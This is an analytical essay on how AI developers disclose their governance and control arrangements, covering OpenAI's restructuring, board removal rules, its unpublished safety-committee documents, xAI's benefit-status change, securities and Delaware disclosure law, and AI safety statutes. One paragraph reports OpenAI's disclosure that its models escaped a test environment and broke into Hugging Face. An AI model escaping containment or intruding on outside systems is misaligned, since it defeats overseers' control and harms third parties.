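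In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business, but outsiders could not tell how much control that meant. SoftBank had invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. Its finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. Not For Private Gain's table of safeguards from that month lists "Unknown" for whether the new company would keep the stop-and-assist promise.

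The terms became public in late October. The agreement signed by OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) runs to six pages, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Several of them bear directly on control:

- The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Only the nonprofit's own board can decide to give up this stock.
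- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or, with an exception for acquisitions, to create other stock that can vote on directors.
- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may observe all of the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
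- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter and, at least once a year, a public report on its progress towards the mission.

The Charter thus changed from a voluntary disclosure into a required one, but publication does not make it binding. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the stop-and-assist promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

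The attorneys general acted much like the outside reader Stein-Perlman had wanted for Anthropic's trust agreement. They saw documents the public could not, and Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. Unlike a certifier that issues only a pass or a fail, they also published the conditions. California's agreement also relies on OpenAI's assurance that it left out no material facts, so handing over an incomplete file would be risky for the company.

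OpenAI and California declare in one clause that their agreement contains all of their terms and that no other understandings exist between them. This comes close to the completeness that Milgrom's argument needs, because outsiders don't have to wonder about a side deal between the company and the state. The clause does not cover side deals with investors.

### Who can remove OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's own summary, *Our structure*, accurately states that the foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. It omits that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove a director under the certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain noticed. Stockholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

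When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. If each share has one vote, removing a director whom the foundation supports would take 66.7 percent of all votes, or about nine-tenths of the 74 percent that the other shareholders own. They could not reach that threshold without Microsoft.

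The foundation's ordinary shares are therefore a large part of its protection. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the foundation could sell those shares and still appoint the board through Class N. But if it did, owners of two-thirds of all shares could remove its appointees, and Microsoft alone could no longer prevent that. Stockholders could then remove a director for being too cautious, but the foundation would still choose the replacement.

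The published agreements contain a clue to this rule. Both attorneys general describe the nonprofit as having the "sole" power to appoint directors and "the power" to remove them. The buyers in Grossman's model would notice that "sole" is missing from the second phrase and assume that someone else can also remove directors.

OpenAI did not hide the removal rule, since anyone can buy a copy of the 30-page certificate, but it left this term, the least reassuring one, out of the version that most people read. Harvard Business Services' *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post by a firm that registers companies, gives the exact number of authorized shares (23,387,192,707) but does not mention the rule. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on OpenAI's structure also omits it.

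The more practical weakness, which OpenAI states openly, is that the two boards overlap. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, but it also means that almost the same people run the business, oversee it, and decide whether the nonprofit should ever give up its Class N stock. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), by September 2026 OpenAI had added two directors to both boards but had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's, which it had to do by late October.

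### Documents that OpenAI names but has not published

The powers of the Safety and Security Committee depend on two further documents, a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 and a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general, but it does not have to publish them.

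Their contents matter because directors must ignore profit only when they decide "safety and security" issues, a phrase that, according to Aguilar and Bracy, the company's articles of incorporation do not define. If the phrase covers only the release of new models, directors may weigh stockholders' interests in most decisions. The committee has far more power if the phrase also covers how the company tests models internally or which military contracts it signs.

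The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier escapes. It repeated its request from the previous November that OpenAI publish the 2024 resolution, and also asked the company to disclose the relevant contract wording.

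In Dye's model, a company can stay silent because outsiders do not know whether it has anything to disclose. OpenAI does not have that excuse, because California's agreement identifies the resolution by its date and describes the contract, so outsiders know that both exist. Harm from publication is not a convincing excuse either, since a resolution on a committee's powers is unlikely to contain prices or technical secrets. OpenAI may think that publication would limit its options the next time it and the committee disagree about a release, but the committee's power is only useful to outsiders if its interpretation is fixed.

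A better explanation is that the attorneys general, OpenAI's most powerful outside audience, have already read what they need. They can take the company to court, and its senior executives must be available to meet California's office every quarter. Once the attorneys general are satisfied, publishing the text gains OpenAI only the good opinion of people with much less leverage. They may not be fully satisfied, however. Aguilar and Bracy report that California has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI.

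OpenAI has also disclosed only some of the terms of the foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It has said that the foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but not how much. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could make the foundation favor speed over caution when it reviews new models. Readers cannot judge how strong that incentive is without knowing the number of shares.

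The yearly report could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's first was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it should cover, including how the committee has used its authority. But the agreement with California requires only that the reports "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". A company could meet that requirement by listing only its successes, as the managers in Shin's model would.

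### Facts that came out in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The trial revealed facts that OpenAI had not volunteered, some of them flattering to the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He added that the committee's requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

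This is good news about OpenAI's governance, and in the five-developer example a company with good news publishes it. OpenAI stayed silent, and outsiders who took that to mean the committee had never used its powers would have been wrong.

The company may have kept quiet because investors could see a delayed model as lost revenue, and rivals could take the delay as a sign that the model had dangerous new abilities, the same problem that Ding's laboratories face when they consider a warning. Kolter did not explain when or why the committee had intervened, so skeptics can still suspect that the delays were short. Even so, two formal delays are better evidence that the committee works than any description of its authority.

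Other facts from the case were less welcome. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Sam Altman in May that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. California's agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. Outsiders need to know about such financial ties to assess those decisions.

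Litigation is a useful check because opposing lawyers, not the company, choose what comes out. But they look for evidence that helps their client, and a trial covers only the matters in dispute, so it is no substitute for a full set of documents.

### A confidential S-1

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) announced the filing in a few sentences on 8 June 2026. The company gave an unusually frank reason: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." It had not decided when to list and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private.

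An expected leak can force a company to disclose, but only what the leak would have revealed, which in this case was the existence of the filing. The announcement contained nothing about who controls OpenAI, and the S-1 itself had not been made public by early December. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of public concern about AI safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that the company has cut the size of its current funding round because investors showed less interest than it expected.

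Several groups have tried to influence what the S-1 will contain. A coalition of state attorneys general asked the SEC to make sure executives' conflicts of interest were made public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, which urged the SEC to require full disclosure of the risks that OpenAI's governance poses to investors. Their commentary also argues that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, but the state's announcement gives no valuation, so the public can't check the price.

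These groups want the information for different reasons. The state officials want to protect their citizens and investment funds as buyers of OpenAI's stock. EyesOnOpenAI includes organizations concerned mainly with the charity, but it also framed its request as investor protection, since that is the SEC's job. A disclosure written for investors would probably treat the nonprofit's control as a risk to their returns, but most of the facts in it would be just as useful to a reader who wants the nonprofit to be strong.

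### Google DeepMind and Meta

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, publish the usual filings of listed companies, which show who has power at the top. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half of the votes at Alphabet, because the founders of both companies hold shares with ten votes each.

Filings of this kind show who controls the parent company, but its stockholders don't vote on whether to release an AI model. To understand how Google DeepMind is governed, an outsider would want to know who can stop a release of Gemini, whether Google's management can overrule that person, and whether anyone outside the company must be told about it. The elections of Alphabet's directors would look the same whether an internal committee had great influence over these decisions or none.

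Google has been secretive about such a body before. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but did not announce who sat on it. Outsiders knew the board was supposed to exist, but they couldn't judge its independence without knowing who its members were.

With the Oversight Board's trust agreement, Meta has shown that it can accept detailed public governance documents when they do not affect who controls the company.

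The skeptical inference is sensible for both companies. An outsider who hears of no special arrangement should assume that management decides, subject to the founders' votes. Neither company has told the public that a trust or a nonprofit restrains it, so its silence misleads fewer people than a vague summary of a trust would. Their investors also have less reason to ask about AI governance, since AI is only one part of a very large business.

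### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI shows that a company can drop a commitment when nobody is monitoring it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit and became a benefit corporation the following month, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It gave up that status in May 2024, but this became public only on 25 August 2025, through CNBC and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit whose lawyers also work on the Not For Private Gain campaign.

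xAI described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in November 2024, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and again in May 2025, a year after it had dropped the status. The statement was false and easy to check, though it may have been a lawyer's mistake.

A verifiable statement constrains a company only if someone is likely to verify it. The amendment was in xAI's charter, and OpenAI, as xAI's opponent in court, had a motive to look it up. The change still took 15 months to become widely known.

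The change also ended xAI's obligation to publish annual benefit reports. Nevada requires these reports from benefit corporations, although they may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. Anyone who noticed that xAI's reports were missing might have guessed why, but few people would have looked for them.

SpaceX now owns xAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so xAI, like Google DeepMind, is part of a larger company. SpaceX's filings for its own share sale also drew criticism. Bloomberg Government reports that SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to examine them carefully, but its concern was whether the financial figures were reliable. The filings describe voting at SpaceX, so outsiders are unlikely to learn from them who can stop the release of a new version of Grok, xAI's model.

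### DeepSeek, and an index that relies on disclosure

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is a useful comparison because it is closely held. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on its structure consists only of the words "For-profit company", and the entries for two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are no more detailed. Outsiders have little basis for inferring more. DeepSeek may have no unusual arrangements, or it may have some that only its owners know about.

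The institute collects this evidence for its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives each developer letter grades. Its entries for Anthropic and OpenAI draw heavily on the companies' own announcements. The Anthropic entry refers to "increasing supermajorities" of stockholders who can change the trust but omits the percentages, as the company did in 2023. An expert who graded OpenAI from its entry alone would not learn about the two-thirds removal rule.

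An index like this partly measures how much a developer has said about itself. That gives developers some reason to publish, but the easiest way to improve an entry is to write a favorable summary. The institute could reduce this problem by recording which documents it has read in full and which it knows only from the company's description.

### What prompted each release

| Developer | Document or fact | Status in early December 2026 | What prompted release |
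| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Charter | Public since 2018 | Choice; the attorneys general now require it |
| OpenAI | Summary of its structure, including the warrant | Public, without the number of shares | Choice |
| OpenAI | Terms agreed with Delaware and California | Public since October 2025 | Regulators |
| OpenAI | Certificate of incorporation of the new company | Public since October 2025 | State filing rule |
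| OpenAI | Resolution and contract on the safety committee's powers | Private; California receives the contract | Not released |
| OpenAI | Delays to models; executives' shared investments | Partly public since 2026 | Litigation |
| OpenAI | Draft S-1 | Confidential; existence public since June 2026 | Expected leak |
| Anthropic | Trust agreement | Public since October 2026 | Listing |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's filings | Public, but about the parent | Listing |
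| Meta | Company filings | Public, but not about AI decisions | Listing |
| Meta | Oversight Board's trust agreement | Public | Choice |
| xAI | End of benefit corporation status | Took effect in May 2024, news since August 2025 | Outside lawyers and journalists |
| DeepSeek | Governance documents | None in the Future of Life Institute's evidence | Not released |

Developers chose to publish principles, summaries and the rules of a board that reviews posts. The binding rules on who controls a developer became public because of a state filing, a regulator or a stock market listing. No developer in the table published such rules in response to a rival's disclosure, which is the response the unraveling argument depends on.

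The argument's fourth premise, that every audience wants the same thing, seems to fail most clearly of the five. OpenAI blamed its governance for lost investment and did not advertise the delays its safety committee had caused, and both facts would have pleased people who wanted a strong nonprofit. The fifth premise, that outsiders notice an omission and interpret it skeptically, also fails. The removal rule and xAI's change of status were public, but few people looked.

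Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek benefit more than OpenAI from doubt about whether documents exist (premise 2), because OpenAI has named its most important unpublished texts in a public agreement. The false statements about xAI show that premise 3 depends on somebody checking. The cost of publishing (premise 1) may explain why OpenAI wants to keep its S-1 confidential for now, since the filing contains financial information that rivals could use, but that cost does little to explain the missing resolution on the safety committee.

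Anthropic's filing in October probably did not put much pressure on the others. Anthropic had to publish its terms once it decided to list, whatever they were, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from its disclosure about the developers that stayed silent. OpenAI could still set a precedent by publishing the 2024 resolution before its own S-1 appears.

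## What the law already requires

Some of the laws that cover AI developers' governance arrangements require a company to disclose who elects its directors and how its stockholders can vote. The others, including nearly all the laws written specifically for AI developers, require a company to describe how it manages safety risks internally. A developer can comply fully with these safety laws and still tell the public almost nothing about who could overrule its safety staff.

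### Exhibits to a share-sale filing

Regulation S-K sets out what a company must put in an S-1. Under Item 601 of the regulation, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the company must attach:

- its certificate of incorporation and bylaws, with a complete new copy whenever it amends them;
- the instruments that define the rights of the people who will hold the securities;
- any voting trust agreement, under which a trustee votes shares on behalf of their owners;
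- material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business.

A company must file a material contract if either side still has obligations under it. A company filing for the first time must also attach material contracts it signed in the previous two years, even if they have ended. Anthropic filed in October 2026, so these rules did not require it to include any version of its trust agreement that it had signed in 2023 and later replaced.

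The material-contract heading covers only contracts to which the company or a subsidiary is a party, or in which it has a beneficial interest. If three investors privately agree to vote together and the company does not sign, it does not have to file their agreement as a material contract.

Anthropic filed its trust agreement in the 99 series, which is for additional exhibits that a company wishes to include. The filing may still have been required, since a share that elects most of the board clearly affects other stockholders' rights. But it is unclear which exhibit heading would require the next developer to file a similar agreement. A trust with no beneficiaries that was created to own a share of its own is not obviously a voting trust.

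Even if a developer could leave out the agreement, it would have to explain the trust's power in the S-1 itself. Item 202, in the eCFR's *Description of registrant's securities*, requires a company to outline the voting rights of the stock it is selling, including the vote needed for stockholders to act. If another class of stock materially limits those rights, the company must describe that class well enough for investors to understand the limits. It must also describe provisions in its certificate or bylaws that could delay or prevent a takeover by merger or similar transaction, but this requirement does not cover obstacles that are only in a contract. These descriptions can be brief.

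Other parts of Regulation S-K require a company to list in a table everyone known to own more than 5 percent of a class of its voting stock, and to explain any arrangement under which someone else chose a director. Together, these rules give investors a fairly complete picture of who controls a company, but they don't require it to explain who can stop the release of an AI model. A safety committee's charter is neither a contract nor an instrument that defines stockholders' rights, so no exhibit heading clearly covers it.

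### What a company may black out

Item 601(b)(10)(iv) lets a company remove terms from a material contract without prior permission if the terms are not material and the company actually treats them as private. The company must mark the exhibit index, put a notice on the exhibit's first page and bracket each omission. SEC staff can ask for the full text and the company's reasoning, and can make the company restore terms if they find that reasoning inadequate.

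A company would struggle to redact a trust's override terms under this rule, because the vote needed to strip the trust of its power over the board is likely to be material to anyone buying the shares. The rule also appears only under the headings for material contracts and for mergers and similar transactions, and the headings for certificates, bylaws and voting trust agreements have no equivalent. Companies may read the rule more broadly, though. Rijo's inventory shows that Anthropic cited it when redacting financing agreements it had filed as instruments defining holders' rights.

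A company can also leave out the schedules attached to an agreement if they contain nothing material to an investment or voting decision, but it must list what it omitted. Readers may therefore see the main text of a stockholders' agreement without the full list of stockholders who signed it.

### When the filing becomes public

A company can have the SEC review its S-1 privately before making it public. According to Fried Frank (2025), this option was open in 2012 to "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller issuers. In 2017 the SEC extended the option to all companies planning a first share sale, and in March 2025 the agency widened it again.

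According to Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements*, the company must publish its registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where executives present the offering to investors. The SEC releases its correspondence with the company at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Outsiders can then check whether SEC staff pushed the company to explain its governance more clearly.

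Anthropic's draft stayed confidential for almost five months, and the public had 24 days to read the S-1 before trading began. A company that abandons its offering before the 15-day deadline can keep its drafts private, so the draft OpenAI submitted in June may never become public.

Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements* notes that private companies generally have to register with the SEC, even without listing, once they pass certain thresholds of assets and shareholders. The main threshold is more than $10 million in assets and a class of stock held by 2,000 people, or by 500 who are not accredited investors. The exhibit table in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.600 — Exhibits* shows that this registration requires the same governance documents as an S-1. But most employees who received their stock as pay do not count towards the shareholder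 limit, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder, however many people invest in it. A developer can therefore raise billions of dollars and remain below the threshold.

Private companies file far less than public ones. A company that raises money through the most common exemption from registration files a short notice called Form D, which lists its directors and executives and the amount raised, but not the investors or their terms. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a federal register of companies' owners, which was never open to the public. The act exempted large operating companies from the start, and the Treasury exempted all US companies in March 2025.

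After listing, a company must file amended certificates and bylaws in full, and file new or amended material contracts with its next quarterly or annual report. These rules may change. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins complained that Regulation S-K produces a great deal of immaterial information and ordered a comprehensive review of the regulation. Governance exhibits are not the most likely target, because the review began with executive pay.

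### What Delaware keeps on public file

For a private developer, the certificate of incorporation remains the most important public document. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the state permanently keeps a copy of every certificate and amendment as a public record. The Delaware Code sets the fee for a certified copy at $50 plus $2 a page, so a copy of OpenAI's 30-page certificate would cost $110.

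The certificate must describe the powers of each class of stock, so it shows whether a trust elects directors through a special class. Companies can keep their bylaws private, but Delaware lets them put any rule that belongs in the bylaws into the certificate instead. A developer that wanted the public to see its rules for calling a board meeting could put them there.

The certificate can also depend on facts outside it, as long as it clearly explains how those facts affect its terms. These can include a decision by any person or body, even the company itself. For example, a certificate might provide that a trust's share elects four directors until a "transition date", which a separate contract defines as the day two named investors give notice. Anyone who buys the certificate can see that the trust's power may end, but not when or who can end it. loops ran into a milder version of this problem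 with the definition of "Founders" in Anthropic's certificate.

### What stockholders can see

Delaware gives stockholders rights that the public does not have. Under section 218 of the Delaware Code, a company must keep a copy of any voting trust agreement at its office, where any stockholder or beneficiary of the trust can read it during business hours. Trustees must also deliver a copy of every amendment. An ordinary voting agreement only has to be in writing and signed, and the section does not give other stockholders a right to read it.

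Section 220 is broader. A stockholder who has a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder, can demand to inspect a company's "books and records". The stockholder must make the demand in writing and under oath, and say which records they want and why. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

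Until 2025, Delaware law did not define the "books and records" that stockholders may inspect, and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails. An amendment enacted on 25 March 2025 limited the term to a list of formal documents. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains that a stockholder who wants anything else must now show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. Previously, the stockholder only had to show that the records were more likely than not to be necessary.

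The narrower list still covers a good deal of governance:

- the certificate and bylaws, with any agreement that they incorporate by reference;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials that directors received before acting;
- certain contracts in which the company gives current or prospective stockholders rights over its decisions;
- the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence.

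The list does not mention trust agreements. A stockholder of a developer like Anthropic might still have obtained the trust agreement while the company was private, by arguing that the certificate incorporated it or that the directors had received it when they approved the trust. The board's records should also show what powers it has given its safety committee. At OpenAI, however, the nonprofit's board passed the 2024 resolution on the committee, and the nonprofit has no stockholders who could request its records directly.

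Inspection does not normally make documents public. The company can restrict what the stockholder does with them and redact anything unrelated to the stated purpose. Mayer Brown points out that the documents may become public if the stockholder sues and includes them in court filings. Employees face further obstacles. Those who hold only unexercised options are not yet stockholders, and start-ups often ask employees to waive their inspection rights.

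### The public benefit statement

Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, covering its public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

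The company has to make the statement public only if its certificate or bylaws require it. The certificate or bylaws can also require an outside standard or certification. Without such clauses, the board sets its own objectives, chooses how to measure them and has to report the results only to stockholders.

None of the four required parts concerns who controls the company. A company could write an excellent statement without mentioning who elects its directors, and one that had just weakened its trust would not have to report the change. Public statements would therefore reveal little about override terms, even if every developer published one.

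### Nonprofits

US tax law requires more openness from charities than Delaware requires from companies. Under section 6104 of the Internal Revenue Code, anyone can ask a charity for its application for tax exemption, the supporting papers, the IRS's reply and its last three annual returns. The charity can meet this duty by posting the documents online, and most charities can withhold their donors' names.

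The application normally includes the founding documents, so it shows how a nonprofit started out but may be a poor guide to its current rules. The annual return, Form 990, is more up to date. On it, a charity reports how many of its directors are independent, whether members or others can elect directors, and whether anyone else must approve the board's decisions. It must also describe significant changes to its governing documents.

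On the form, the charity states whether, and how, it made its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy available to the public. A charity that kept both private can say so, and federal tax law doesn't require it to do more. The public learns that the documents exist, so the charity has one less excuse for not discussing them, but the public still can't read them.

A charity must also list related companies and its share of their ownership. This would show a nonprofit parent's stake in an AI developer, but not a contract that limits how the nonprofit can use its votes. With an extension, a charity whose tax year ends in December can wait until the middle of the following November to file its return, so it could report an October 2025 restructuring more than a year later.

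These rules apply to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. A trust that controls a company but is not a tax-exempt charity does not file Form 990, so a developer can use such a trust to have outsiders elect its board without becoming subject to the rules.

### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

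A developer can redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules turn some unverifiable statements about safety governance into verifiable ones.

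Suppose a developer writes that its chief safety officer must approve every release and that a board committee hears appeals. Under SB 53, publishing this would be risky if it were untrue. But the developer does not have to add that investors can replace the committee's members, or that the chief executive can dismiss the safety officer.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

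The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and appears to require large developers to file a statement there naming their main owners. That would bring New York closer than California to requiring developers to disclose who controls them. But a list of owners can be misleading about who has power. At Anthropic, it would include Amazon, which has no general vote, and might omit the trust, whose one share has no economic value.

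The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

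The safety chapter covers internal governance in more detail than SB 53. Signatories must assign responsibility for serious risks at each level of the company, including oversight by a committee of the board or a similar body, and give the people responsible enough staff, money and access to information. They describe these arrangements in a framework that they send to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where it helps to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

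The EU's regulator may therefore know which committee oversees a model's risks even when the public does not. But it doesn't automatically learn who can remove the committee's members, because the code covers how a company manages risk but not how its owners control it.

### Bills before Congress

None of the three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside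 AI companies.

None of these provisions would require a developer to tell the public who elects its directors or who can override a trust. Evaluators inside a company might learn how its safety decisions work in practice, but their job would be to assess models. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still apply where they go further.

### What a private developer can keep closed

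The table shows who has a legal right to see each governance arrangement at a Delaware developer that has not registered with the SEC, and what changes when the developer sells shares to the public.

| Arrangement | While the developer is private | After it sells shares to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes of stock and the directors each elects | Public | Public |
| Bylaws | Stockholders with a proper purpose | Public |
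| Names of large stockholders | Stockholders with a proper purpose; possibly New York's regulator from 2027 | Public above 5 percent of a voting class |
| Voting trust agreement | Stockholders and the trust's beneficiaries | Public |
| Agreement of a trust that owns its own share | Its parties; other stockholders only if it is among the company's books and records | Effect on voting rights is public; the full text probably is too |
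| Voting agreement that the company has not signed | Its parties | No clear duty to file |
| Investors' veto rights in a contract with the company | Stockholders with a proper purpose, for most such contracts | Public if material |
| Powers of the board's safety committee | Stockholders with a proper purpose; regulators in part | No clear duty to file |

The public rights in the middle column extend only to the certificate. A developer can choose to put its override terms there, as Anthropic did with one of its amendment thresholds, or leave them in a contract. If it does the latter, AI safety laws would still require it to publish its procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it could keep the vote needed to replace the people who make that decision undisclosed for as long as it remained a private company.

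## When mandated disclosure does better than voluntary disclosure

A private developer can lawfully keep its override terms secret, as Anthropic did for about three years, but that alone does not justify a law requiring publication. In the earlier example where publishing costs 10, the strongest four-fifths of developers publish and the rest stay silent. Requiring the rest to publish would cost each of them 10. Outsiders already value the silent group correctly on average, so the law would only help them tell a developer worth 5 from one worth 15. The law does more harm than good unless that knowledge is worth more than 10 per developer to somebody.

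Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, describe a similar result as the key finding of earlier research. If every customer can understand a disclosure, either sellers make it voluntarily or nobody would prefer a law requiring it. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to show that the real world differs from these models in a way that changes the result.

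### Benefits that the developer ignores

A published trust agreement is useful to people who will never work for the developer, invest in it or buy from it. Legislators can use it to judge whether to rely on the company's promises. Lawyers drafting a trust for another developer can copy a good clause or avoid a bad one. The developer earns nothing from these uses, so it ignores them when deciding whether to publish.

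*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models disclosure that is costly and has both private and social value, and finds that firms' voluntary choices are often bad for society as a whole. Suppose that publishing costs a developer 10, brings it 7 in goodwill, and is worth 8 to everyone else. The developer won't publish voluntarily, although publishing would produce a net gain of 5. A mandate would secure that gain. But if publishing cost 20, the same mandate would produce a net loss of 5, and a legislator who can't measure the benefit to everyone else won't know whether a mandate would do more good than harm.

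Admati and Pfleiderer find that minimum precision requirements and subsidies each help in some cases but not in others, and that neither method is always better. For governance, the government might subsidize disclosure by preferring to buy AI services from developers that publish their terms. In the fixed-cost example, a subsidy of 5 would halve the cost of publishing and lower the disclosure threshold from 20 to 10. The developers with the weakest terms would still disclose nothing, and they are the ones legislators most need to know about.

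A precision rule suits governance terms better than most information because it can be as simple as requiring a developer that mentions a supermajority to state the percentage. Adding a number to a blog post takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit to the public would justify the rule.

### Readers who can't follow a trust agreement

Fishman and Hagerty drop the assumption that every customer understands what a seller discloses. If too few do, the seller may not disclose at all. The earlier calculation about audiences with private access shows one way this can happen. Readers who can't follow a trust agreement think the same of a developer whether or not it publishes, so only readers who can follow it give the developer a reason to publish. If only a fifth of readers can follow the agreement and publishing costs 10, even the strongest developer doesn't publish.

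In their model, a mandate benefits the customers who understand the disclosure, does not affect the rest, and harms the seller. They therefore expect mandates in markets where product information is relatively hard to understand. Trust agreements are hard to understand, but the result also means that a law requiring developers to post long contracts would mostly help lawyers and specialist journalists. Other people would benefit only if those specialists explained their findings.

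Unlike Fishman and Hagerty's uninformed customers, the naive readers in the Munich experiment would have understood the number if they had seen it, but they overestimated those who stayed silent. A mandate helps naive readers directly. In the earlier example, when a quarter of readers are naive and publishing is free, developers below 20 stay silent, and naive readers value them at 50, five times their true average. If the law made those developers state their strength in a form anyone could read, naive readers would no longer make this mistake.

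### Worse choices before the documents exist

Being able to hide bad results can also affect what a firm does in the first place. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) gives the example of an agent who chooses between a safe project that always yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. An observer can't see the choice, and the agent may or may not receive evidence of the outcome. The agent wants the observer to expect a high outcome.

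Suppose a developer faces this choice when it negotiates a trust with investors. It can accept moderate terms worth 4 now, or hold out for unusual ones that could end up worth 6 or nothing. There is a 50 percent chance that it will be free to publish the result. If outsiders expect it to take the moderate terms, they interpret silence as 4. The developer then does better by gambling, since it can publish a 6 and hide a 0:

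- With no freedom to publish, it gets 4.
- With freedom to publish, it gets 6 or 4, which averages 5.
- Overall it gets 4.5, compared with 4 for the moderate terms.

Outsiders can work this out too, so they expect the gamble, and the developer averages 3. Because it can hide bad terms, it gets a quarter less than it could have. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that when only the agent can reveal the outcome, this loss can approach half but never exceed it, whatever the projects and the chance of having evidence.

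If the law required the developer to publish whenever it could, the gamble would yield 0 or 6 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 3.5. The developer would take the moderate terms and be better off. A developer could therefore reasonably want a law that binds it as well as its competitors. The law might also help in negotiations, because the developer could tell an investor who demanded a secret veto that the veto would become public.

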